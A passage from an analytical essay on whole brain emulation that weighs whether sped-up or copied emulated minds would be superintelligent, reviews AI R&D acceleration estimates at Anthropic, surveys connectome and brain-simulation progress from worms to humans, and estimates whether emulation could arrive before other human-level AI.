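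Deep learning also had backpropagation, which a search through random changes lacks, so researchers didn't need to know which weights mattered. In principle, an engineer could use a method such as Eventprop to do the same for an emulation's spiking neurons. She could then train an emulated adult brain on mathematics problems and let the algorithm choose the changes. Nobody has tried this on anything like a whole brain. The algorithm would also change whatever raised the score, including synapses that hold the emulated person's memories or keep that person stable, and the engineer would have to find the damage with the same slow and expensive tests.

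## Would faster or more numerous minds be superhumanly intelligent?

Because altering a mind is risky and expensive, the first owners of a human emulation might leave it as it is. They could still run it faster, copy it, and save it to restart later.

Mathematics is the kind of work that would gain most from speed. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years, mostly alone, on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that he announced in 1993. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would do seven years of thinking in two and a half days. At five times human speed, about the most that existing chips might allow, it would need 17 months. Its proof would be no deeper than Wiles's, but a human working on the same theorem would have little chance of finishing first.

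### Saved states and loyal copies

People do their best work for only part of the day. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman suggests that emulations could avoid this limit through a more drastic use of the saved snapshots that Sotala describes. Whenever a short task comes up, the owner starts a copy from a snapshot of the emulation at its most productive moment, has the copy do the task, and then deletes the copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

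A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that a person works eight hours a day and averages half of her best rate. A computer that runs her at her best for all 24 hours gets

(24 ÷ 8) × 2 = 6

times as much work from the same hardware.

Long projects would gain less, because deleting a copy loses everything it learned except what it wrote down. Shulman would let a copy learn the background to a job and then save a new state. But somebody who works on a problem for ten years keeps changing her mind about it, and she cannot do that if she is repeatedly reset to the same saved state.

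Training would be a better investment than it is for people, because one copy could be trained and then duplicated any number of times. At the earlier price of $40,000 an hour, a 1,000-hour course would cost $40 million. Divided among 1,000 copies, that would be $40,000 each, the price of running one copy for an hour.

Shulman thinks steadily improving the copies' skills could matter even more than saved states. An owner could teach thousands of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best as the template for the next generation.

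The same methods could produce workers their owner can trust. Copies made from one saved state start with the same loyalties, which the owner can test beforehand in staged situations. Their values might drift apart as their experiences differed, but they could agree to be deleted before that happened. Shulman calls a group whose members accept this a superorganism, a term Sotala also uses, and expects such groups to outcompete emulations that want to stay alive. Superorganisms would get more work out of each computer, and they could protect their inventions from piracy without help from the courts.

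Some people might agree to these terms. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies.

Even with shared loyalties, the copies could not think as one mind. The first emulations could not exchange memories directly, so a copy that made a discovery would have to explain it to the others in words. If Zheng and Meister are right about human behaviour, it could convey only about 10 bits for each second it experienced.

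### The wages of a copied lawyer

Hanson used the example of an emulated contract lawyer to work out how copying would affect wages. The lawyer does not mind whether more people like her exist, but she will agree to be copied if the copy's life would be worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy repays the loan from its earnings. As long as lawyers earn more than a copy needs, another copy is worth making, so the wage falls until it barely covers the hardware and the lowest standard of living that any emulated lawyer will accept. Many human lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one person make up a large share of the profession.

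The price of hardware determines when this process could start. At the prices given earlier, an emulation running in real time costs 200 times as much as a senior professional, so nobody would gain by copying one. Using saved states might make each hour the emulation runs worth two hours of a human lawyer's time, but chips would still have to become 100 times cheaper for it to break even.

Hanson expects little demand for very fast workers at first. Most learning on the job comes from watching colleagues, who would still be human, and offices and factories would still run at a human pace. Once emulations worked mainly with each other, whole communities of them could run faster.

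He also notes that a large family of copies would have less diversity of thought, which could be a handicap in creative work. The handicap is easy to calculate for a group that averages its members' estimates of some quantity. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has an error of

√(r + (1 – r) ÷ n).

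If the correlation is 0.2 between strangers and 0.8 between copies, the error is 0.46 for a hundred strangers and 0.90 for a hundred copies. Even a million copies could not reduce it below 0.89. An owner could avoid much of this problem by copying several people who think differently, but those copies would not start with the same loyalties.

So copying could transform an economy without producing a better legal argument than the original lawyer could have written on a good day.

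### The fast dog

In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh later made the same point by arguing that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks.

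The example shows that speed alone isn't always enough, but it is less convincing about people, who can write down their results and build on them. A mathematician who can't hold a whole proof in her head can put it on paper and check it line by line. The physicist David Deutsch argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that, because of this difference, a person with enough time and memory could understand anything that any other mind can.

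In a weak sense this must be true of any mind that runs as a program, because a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation by hand. Suppose a superintelligence uses 10^15 operations a second and a person needs ten seconds for each operation. She would need 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, to work through one second of the machine's thought. If she ran a million times faster, it would still take 300 years, and she could get every step right without understanding the thought. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that every deep idea divides into parts small enough for a human to grasp. Many mathematical ideas do, but nobody has shown that all deep ideas do.

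A human mind may also be unable to make use of a thousand years of experience. Hanson warns that after a few hundred or a few thousand years, emulations might go mad or find it harder and harder to learn. Cannell's estimate that a lifetime of sensory input would roughly fill the brain's synapses also suggests a limit, though Bostrom, in the passage that AI Impacts reprints, thinks it unclear whether people ever use up their long-term memory. The owner could restore a younger backup, but it would lack everything the older mind had learned since.

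### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid growth in computing resources, from a rapid growth in intelligence. The effect of extra speed depends on what is sped up. If emulated people and their simulated world both run 1,000 times faster, nothing changes for the people. They have the same thoughts and make the same mistakes, only sooner by an outside clock.

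If the people speed up and the world doesn't, they have longer to think about everything they observe. Their decisions should improve, but they receive less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a given amount of information, though he is less sure of this than of the reverse case, in which a slow thinker has more information than she can use.

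He points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, but he admits that speed and intelligence are hard to separate. He favours defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and speed helps in the many environments that have deadlines. For example, a chess player who can think for a year between moves will beat an equally skilled player who has only a minute.

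Extra computing could also support more people at the original speed, but each would be as limited as before. Their society might produce more inventions a year, and Hutter accepts that it could be more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. However, he sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

A 1999 chess game gives some support to both sides. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The crowd held out for 62 moves, which hardly any of its members could have done alone, but it lost. However, voting is a crude way to organise a group, and most of the voters were far weaker than Kasparov. Fifty thousand copies of Kasparov would all have been as strong as he was,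 and they would not have had to rely on voting.

### Waiting for the world

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, thinks a mind can't become superhuman by itself. In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, he argued that intelligence depends on a rich exchange between senses, actions and surroundings, so it can't arise in a brain sealed off from the world. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the global brain.

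An emulation would start with a lifetime of such exchange behind it, so Heylighen's argument does not rule out long periods of productive thought. Wiles needed little more than paper, a library and occasional advice. But to a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, a colleague's one-minute answer would seem to take nearly 17 hours, and a ten-hour laboratory test more than a year.

These waits limit how much speed can achieve. Suppose that a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of physical experiments, and that nobody can hurry the experiments. Thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the eight years to about three days, but the experiments still take two years. The whole project runs

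1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) = 4.98

times faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to show how little a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The table gives the speed-up of the whole project.

| Share of the project that nobody can hurry | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
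| None | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experiments take up a fifth of the project, nearly all of the possible gain comes from the first hundredfold increase in speed.

The share isn't fixed, however. Scientists plan their experiments around their own limited time, and a scientist with centuries to think could choose experiments more carefully, simulate some of them and run others in parallel. If she halved the time they took, the project would run almost ten times faster. Other delays would be harder to shorten. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives examples from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models: however intelligent a system is, it has to wait to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it cannot hold an election before the constitution allows.

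Bottlenecks also weaken a well-known argument for runaway growth, which Hutter quotes in Yudkowsky's version. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. But if a fifth of the original two years goes into building factories, and faster computers don't speed up that work, no doubling can take less than about five months. Computers would still become about a thousand times faster after ten doublings, which would take about seven years if physical limits allowed them, but their speed would never become infinite.

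### Thirty thousand agents

AI companies already run many copies of the same system at once. Anthropic published figures in a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

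Anthropic's 30,000 extra workers do not appear to have sped up its progress enormously, which suggests that numbers alone are not enough. The company's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The document released with a new Claude model in September put it at a factor of at least 1.5, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

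Later estimates are higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on a combined set of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those central figures, AI has increased the pace by about 70%.

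Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from the METR report that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current ones. Outsiders can't easily check these judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative.

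Whether the true figure is above or below two, it is far smaller than the gains in particular kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A bottleneck could explain the difference. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster but did not speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, so exaggeration could also explain much of the difference.

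More code may not lead to more good ideas either. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's figures, one contributor says they can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

This evidence is a poor guide to what copies of able humans would achieve, because the agents still depend on people for the most difficult work. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. Thirty thousand copies of a leading researcher could make those contributions and check each other's work, so they might speed up progress much more than the agents have.

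Some of the acceleration must come from better agents rather than more of them, because Claude became more capable during the same period. Progress in AI also depends on computing power for experiments, which the agents have to share. Copies of human researchers would have to share it too, and they would need a great deal more computing power just to run.

### Three forms, two within reach

Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence makes it easier to say what each kind of improvement could achieve.

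| Improvement | Form it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Speed | Events that nobody can hurry |
| More copies | Collective | Work that has to happen in sequence, and shared blind spots |
| Saved states | None alone, but they raise the output of fast or numerous minds | The original person's best |
| Changes to the mind itself | Quality | Knowing which changes help |

An emulation running at five times real time would hardly count as a speed superintelligence, since Bostrom has much larger speedups in mind. A collective superintelligence would have to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system, including the world's scientists working together, so a hundred brilliant copies would not qualify just by outperforming any single person. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. At the earlier price, even a million copies would cost $350 trillion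 a year.

Neither speed nor copying changes what one mind can grasp, so neither directly produces quality superintelligence. The emulations might still reach it by studying and redesigning emulated brains. Their experimental subjects would also be programs, so faster hardware would speed up both the experiments and the researchers. A ten-year trial of an altered mind would take less than four days at 1,000 times real time, but it would need as much computation as a slower trial.

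## Could either route arrive before other kinds of AI?

Fast or numerous emulated researchers would make little difference if other AI systems already did the same work better. So it matters which kind of AI comes first, and that depends largely on how quickly neuroscience advances. Neuromorphic chips already exist, but nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal.

### From the worm to the human brain

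Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress in five species on mapping how neurons are wired, recording their activity, and building models.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete connectomes | About half the neurons | Whole nervous system in a crawling body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Single circuits, such as those that steady the eyes |
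| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete connectomes of a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole brain, with point neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples from patients | Whole brain, with point neurons and invented wiring |

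The worm shows how hard even a tiny nervous system is to copy. Its first connectome, published in 1986, took 15 years. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, built a model that moves a simulated body but gets no signals back from that body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, adds this feedback and crawls in a realistic zigzag. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, whereas living worms learn to approach smells they associate with food.

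Part of the problem is that worms move. Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width each second, so microscopes can follow less than a third of its neurons. The wiring can also be a poor guide to how signals travel. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the connectome did not predict, because worm neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't connected to.

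Zebrafish larvae are easier to record. ZAPBench recorded one larva's brain activity and then imaged the wiring of the same brain. Such matched data are very rare. Schons expected the connectome to be finished in 2026. Models of single circuits already predict how the fish holds its eyes still, and a simulated larva can follow a moving scene, but neither task involves lasting learning.

The best-known fly model, published by Philip Shiu and colleagues in 2024, covers the whole brain but is extremely simple. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that every neuron has the same threshold and delays. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant, which the team found by trial and error. Schons adds that most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test and that the model doesn't fly, court or learn. Mineault also warns that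 wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. A method that works for flies may therefore fail for mice.

The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse brain. The 2024 simulation of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, was more a test of what a supercomputer could do than of a theory of the brain. Its wiring came from an MRI scan of one of its makers. Schons says that it gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and covered about five minutes of brain activity.

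None of these whole-brain models learns over hours or days as the animal does. Schons considers changes in wiring essential to an emulation, but Zanichelli and colleagues leave them out of their minimum standard. The first fly emulation announced as "minimal" could therefore be unable to remember anything.

### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation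 of a fruit fly*.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains how the demonstration worked. Simulated sugar or dust activated sensory neurons in Shiu's model, which then ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon's program read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turned it into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". An existing model of the fly's body carried out the instruction using ready-made controllers for walking and grooming. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord coordinate the legs, and Eon simulated none of them. A short set of rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

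Eon admitted much of this in a technical post. It called the activity shown in the visual system "somewhat decorative" and said the work did not prove that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. Supporters of emulation also objected to the stronger claim, for example in Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

Bing Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington showed how misleading such a video can be. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they trained an artificial network to connect a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Realistic movement is therefore weak evidence that the brain behind it is correct. Brunton's team began the project in December 2025, before Eon's video appeared. According to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, she knew that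 many people had had the same idea because she had reviewed several grant applications for similar work.

The paper's peer reviewers agreed with the warning but found the experiment incomplete. The team hadn't tested whether a randomly wired network would do as well as the worm's connectome. Worms also crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm for the legs. The experiment shows that a trained link can make up for the wrong brain, but not whether the worm's wiring helped.

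A newer connectome should make better tests possible. It covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Programmers soon used it to play video games. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most did not simulate the full path from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said that it had learned only one song and made little use of what the fly saw.

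### Too few recordings and too few people

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more basic obstacle than computing power. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once and one by one. Most large recordings track calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, and take only 1 to 30 samples a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would produce

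70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second.

The largest recordings of brain activity measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives about 20 million measurements a second. Recording a whole human brain would take about 860,000 times as many. More equipment won't easily close the gap, because light can't reach deep into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

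Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then using that knowledge to infer how neurons in a scanned mammalian brain behave. This might work, but they say the inference is still an unsolved problem. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and fewer than 5,000 including those in related fields.

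Mapping has advanced much faster than recording. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of each neuron, would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its size so cheap light microscopes can show the synapses. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to trace. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, cuts the human work about 80-fold.

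That last saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading cost to between $90 million and $260 million. The total could fall to $100 million only if imaging also became much cheaper. Elsewhere in his essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which fits these figures better. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the mouse connectome, compared with six years for the fly's.

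A connectome is only one part of an emulation. Schons estimates the following for complete ones.

| Emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | How far off he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | – |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

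Schons's mouse and human estimates assume that the smaller emulations succeed. With his full margin of error, the human date could slip to the late 2090s. His cost estimate also looks low. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so scaling up Wellcome's proofreading figure gives $110 billion to $320 billion, even after the 80-fold saving. His budget depends on software taking over nearly all the proofreading, which he expects to happen.

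He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. It would not have any particular person's memories or training. The plans for copying a leading mathematician or lawyer require a later, harder kind of emulation that preserves an individual.

### Why learning may be harder to copy than wiring

A scan captures the brain at one moment. To simulate what the brain does next, the modeller has to know how each part responds to its inputs and how those inputs change it. The responses take milliseconds, and neuroscientists have equations for them that have held up for decades. Synapses change strength over minutes or hours, and new ones grow over days or weeks. Scientists know much less about these slower changes, which depend on chains of chemical reactions inside the cell and on which genes are active.

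They are also hard to measure. The microscopes that show every synapse work only on dead tissue, so they can't show the same synapse before and after the animal learns something. Neurons in a dish survive repeated measurements, but they may not behave as they do in a brain.

The 2026 memo that estimated how fast an emulation could run on existing chips gives a good reason to think the slow rules, which govern learning, must be accurate. People who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the fast dynamics seem robust. Learning is easier to disrupt, since both lack of sleep and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, interfere with forming new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore behave like a person permanently on such a drug.

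One option in the memo is to grow neurons in dishes to find the rules. A robot would give each neuron a particular signal, wait for a set time, then preserve the cell and examine its molecules. This kills the cell, so each neuron supplies only one measurement, which costs $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the memo's $4 billion allowance for scanning a human brain.

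Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and the researchers test each with 10 kinds of input, in 10 chemical conditions, at 10 points in time. That takes a million measurements, even without repeating any. If the effects of one chemical depend on the level of another, the researchers would also have to test combinations of chemicals, which multiplies the number again.

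Simulating the chemistry would avoid the dishes but is very slow. In one of the best examples, simulating 10 seconds of activity in a single dendritic spine, one of the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Simulating an hour would take 360 times as many, and the simulation included only one of the spine's signalling pathways.

Scanning has unsolved problems too. The memo's $4 billion figure is based on a microscope that would combine the resolution of one existing method with the speed of another. The second method is 56 times faster but can't yet separate the finest fibres. At the slower method's speed, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to scan a human brain, instead of 16,000. But engineers at least know what a better microscope has to do, whereas nobody can yet list all the measurements needed to reconstruct learning. Emulation would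 be easier if people differ mainly in their wiring, because scientists may then have to find the learning rules only once.

### Which is likely to come first?

Forecasts for human-level AI vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Slower forecasts come from a 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 2047. The institute thinks recent results suggest that the median expert is too cautious.

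The fast forecasts put human-level AI before or around the time of the first mouse emulation, and the slow ones put it at about Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Emulation would come first only if AI progressed slowly and brain research went almost as well as Schons hopes. The memo, which forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, calls this very unlikely.

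The memo estimates that even with human-level AI, producing an emulation would still take at least about a year. AI could trace the neurons and design the experiments, but neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. The researchers would first have to find the learning rules, then test the whole method on a mouse. Scanning destroys the brain, so if they missed an important molecule, they could not scan the same brain again. The memo allows six months if everything works the first time, and more than a year otherwise.

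Even that may be too optimistic. Scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 of the improved microscopes, and manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. At 300 a year, building them all would take more than 50 years. A large industrial effort could speed this up, and according to the memo, the instruments are simple enough for that. Still, a delay of several years seems at least as likely as one year.

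By then the emulation would have strong competitors. The 20,000 chips it needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips. Since the emulation would run at one to five times human speed, doing an hour's worth of human thinking would take as much computing as running one copy of the model for 250 to 2,500 hours. Distillation or cheaper chips would help the emulation, but cheaper chips would help its competitors too. The brain also devotes much of its activity to tasks such as controlling the body, which a machine built for intellectual work can leave out.

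The memo concludes that an emulation would be worth its price only for work that requires a particular person. The usual example is a trusted person whose sped-up copy could help keep more powerful AI under control. But an emulation with faulty learning rules might not keep the qualities that made the original trustworthy, and living people with AI assistants would be available much sooner and for far less money.

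### What could reverse the order

The simplest way for emulation to come first is for AI progress to stall. If today's methods stopped improving well short of human ability, brain research would have time to catch up and might supply the missing idea. But the stall would have to last about two decades even on Schons's optimistic dates, and probably longer. Emulation research would also need much more money. The memo estimates its current funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with $100–200 billion for AI research and development.

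A long moratorium would have a similar effect, provided that governments stopped AI development and let brain research continue. Such an agreement would have to be very stable. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it lasted 20 years would be

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

With a 10% annual risk, the chance would be only 12%.

The memo considers a shorter moratorium, one that starts when AI is already powerful enough to do most of the neuroscience. The emulations might then take only a year. To see whether spending money on emulation now would help, suppose that they take T months, that the moratorium has a chance h of collapsing in any month, and that earlier research saves Δ months. The extra chance of finishing in time is roughly

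hΔe^(–hT),

which is greatest when h = 1/T. The memo estimates that $100 million spent in advance would save about 0.3 months. With T = 12, the extra chance is at most

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%.

The memo also gives only about a 1% chance to a future in which such a moratorium exists and emulations are useful enough to justify it. That number is a guess, but the conclusion that research now would save little time depends less on it, because a powerful AI could soon do most of that research better.

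AI below human level could also speed up neuroscience, as PATHFINDER already has. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply through dozens of steps, many of which involve handling tissue manually. If a 20-year programme contained 10 years of laboratory work that nobody could hurry, unlimited intelligence would only halve its length. An AI that could plan and interpret most of the programme would also be close to human level. Faster neuroscience would therefore probably bring emulation sooner, but not before other kinds of AI.

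### Useful parts before a whole brain

Engineers can build neuromorphic designs into other kinds of AI, so these designs do not have to arrive first. NorthPole already runs ordinary language models, and a new learning rule could be useful in an artificial network even if nobody had scanned a brain. The Allen Institute suggests that emulation research could lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. These benefits could arrive decades before an emulated person, because some parts of the brain are much easier to understand than others.

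Some people who worry about AI see this as a reason not to do the research. They argue that nobody can build a complete emulation without first building partial ones. A useful emulation must be able to learn, so its makers would have to discover how the brain learns, or at least develop the tools to find out. AI companies have far more money and computing power than neuroscience laboratories and would probably use the discovery first. Their systems might then gain some of the brain's abilities without the human values that made emulation seem safe. On this view, the research makes the world more dangerous until it has almost completely succeeded.

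Machine learning could increase the danger. A team that doesn't know a biological learning rule might train an artificial substitute. The result might work well, but it would be less human, and AI companies would learn from it how to combine the brain's methods with their own. Such a project would be hard to keep secret for the many years it takes. The objection applies less to mapping, because a connectome doesn't contain the learning rules.

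The memo's author replies that $100 million spent on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. The estimate starts from the assumption that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI. The loose borrowing described earlier supports a low figure, and the memo's author finds almost no influence from brain research in the past five years. Then $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience relevant to computing, so the acceleration is

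0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days.

The memo's estimate doesn't depend on how far away human-level AI is. If it is further away, neuroscience has longer to contribute, but $100 million is a smaller share of the total spent, and the two effects cancel. Using lower and higher inputs gives a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

This is a reasonable estimate for an average $100 million of brain research, but the objection concerns a project that is close to discovering how the brain learns. Past neuroscience never got that far, so its small influence on AI is a poor guide. If such a project had a 1% chance of finding an idea that brought human-level AI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be

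0.01 × 5 × 365 ≈ 18 days,

and with a 10% chance it would be six months. The memo does consider a breakthrough of this size, but it spreads the credit over all relevant neuroscience in proportion to spending, which keeps the answer to a few days. For connectome mapping, a day or so per $100 million seems plausible. For research aimed directly at the learning rules, nobody has a good estimate, and at least one company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm" for use in AI.
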